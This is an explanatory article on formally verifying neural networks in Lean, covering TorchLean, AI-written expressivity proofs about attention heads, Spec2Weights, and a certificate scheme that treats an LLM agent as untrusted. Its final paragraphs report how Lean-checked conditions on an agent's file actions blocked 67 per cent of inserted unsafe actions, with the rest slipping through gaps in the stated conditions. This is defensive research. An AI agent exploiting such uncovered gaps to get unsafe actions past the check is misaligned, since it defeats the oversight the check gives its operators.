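A theorem about a trained network has to include the network, so its statement could contain billions of numbers. Nobody needs to read them, since a computer can check that they match the network's weights. It is harder to make sure that the formal description of the operations matches the program that people run.

*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) presents a system built for this purpose. Programmers can define, train and run networks inside Lean, and the system's theorems refer to the same definition of the network that runs. Engineers usually export a trained network to another format before a verifier analyses it, which can introduce differences, such as in how the network treats padding or an attention mask. A correct proof about the exported version may then not apply to the network people use.

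Rounding is another source of mismatch. Lean's kernel can't check proofs about the computer's built-in floating-point numbers, so George and colleagues wrote a bit-by-bit definition of 32-bit arithmetic that it can use. In one experiment, a search step that took about 0.015 seconds in ordinary Python took about 1,212 seconds with the new arithmetic, some 80,000 times as long. The proof doesn't cover code for graphics processors, so users have to test or assume that it agrees with the formal definition.

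The networks that George and colleagues verified are small. On 30 problems about handwritten digits, their checker in Lean proved six. An outside verifier proved 13, but Lean had not checked its results. Even the six proofs in Lean used fast built-in arithmetic that Lean's kernel can't check. In another test, a simple classifier labelled 349 of 360 digit images correctly, and the checker certified that 318 of those labels would stay the same under small changes to the image.

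AI systems have also begun to prove theorems about what networks can do. In *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention*, Viswanathan, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026) asked how many attention heads (units that work side by side in one layer) a one-layer transformer without an MLP needs to compute a given yes-or-no function of n bits. The question came from a trained model in which people could tell whether a number was odd or even from all the heads together, but not from any single head.

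OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol worked for about nine and a half hours without human help and found exactly how many heads are needed for functions that depend only on how many of the bits are 1. The number of heads equals the number of times the function's answer changes as that count goes from 0 to n. For three bits, "are most of them 1?" gives no, no, yes, yes, which changes once, so one head is enough. "Is the count odd?" gives no, yes, no, yes, which changes three times, so it needs three heads.

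No smaller number of heads would work. Each head adds a fraction to the model's score, and the numerator and denominator are both linear expressions, with the denominator always positive. Multiplying the score by all the denominators therefore keeps its sign, and with H heads it gives a polynomial of degree at most H. Averaging this polynomial over every order of the bits gives a polynomial in the count alone, also of degree at most H, which can change sign at most H times.

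The model then wrote the Lean version in 22 minutes, but Viswanathan and colleagues put considerable effort into stating the question precisely, chose which theorems to keep, and had a Lean expert check that the formal statements matched the intended ones. The theorems describe what this design can compute with the best possible weights. They apply to every network of that design, but they don't show which algorithm a particular trained network uses.

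A network can also be built to fit a specification. In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write the weights of small networks directly from plain-language descriptions, without training. They proved that 12 of 15 such networks, one of them after a correction to a single constant, give exactly the right answer in 32-bit arithmetic on every input in a stated range. Some of these ranges contained up to 10^16 inputs, and no proof took more than a minute of processor time. The proofs also show where a network stops working. One that finds shortest paths is exact for distances up to 4,096 and fails beyond that.

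These networks are easy to verify because people could specify in advance exactly what they should compute, which isn't possible for a chatbot. None of the projects described here includes an AI-written proof about the behaviour of a trained language model.

### What AI provers leave to people

Formal proofs take years to write by hand and few people know how to write them, but AI has made both problems much less important. Gross and colleagues wrote their theorems about Max-of-K by hand in 2024, and an AI system could probably now do much of that work. But their main obstacle was the networks' noise, which a short proof couldn't rule out, and writing proofs faster wouldn't make the noise cancel.

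Better provers also can't supply a rule that people have left out, as an experiment by the company Ascendr illustrates. In *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, Koomullil (2026) uses Lean to check the steps around a language model and treats the model as untrusted. For example, before an AI agent can change a file, a small program checks that the proposed action meets stated conditions. Some of the certificates depend on judgements that Lean can't check, such as whether two sentences mean the same thing, and Koomullil lists these as assumptions.

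When Koomullil inserted unsafe actions into the agent's work, the Lean-checked version blocked 67 per cent of them and no legitimate actions, while a simple list of forbidden patterns blocked 28 per cent. The proofs were valid, but the remaining third got through because the conditions didn't cover them. The log showed which conditions needed extending, but somebody still had to decide what the new ones should be.
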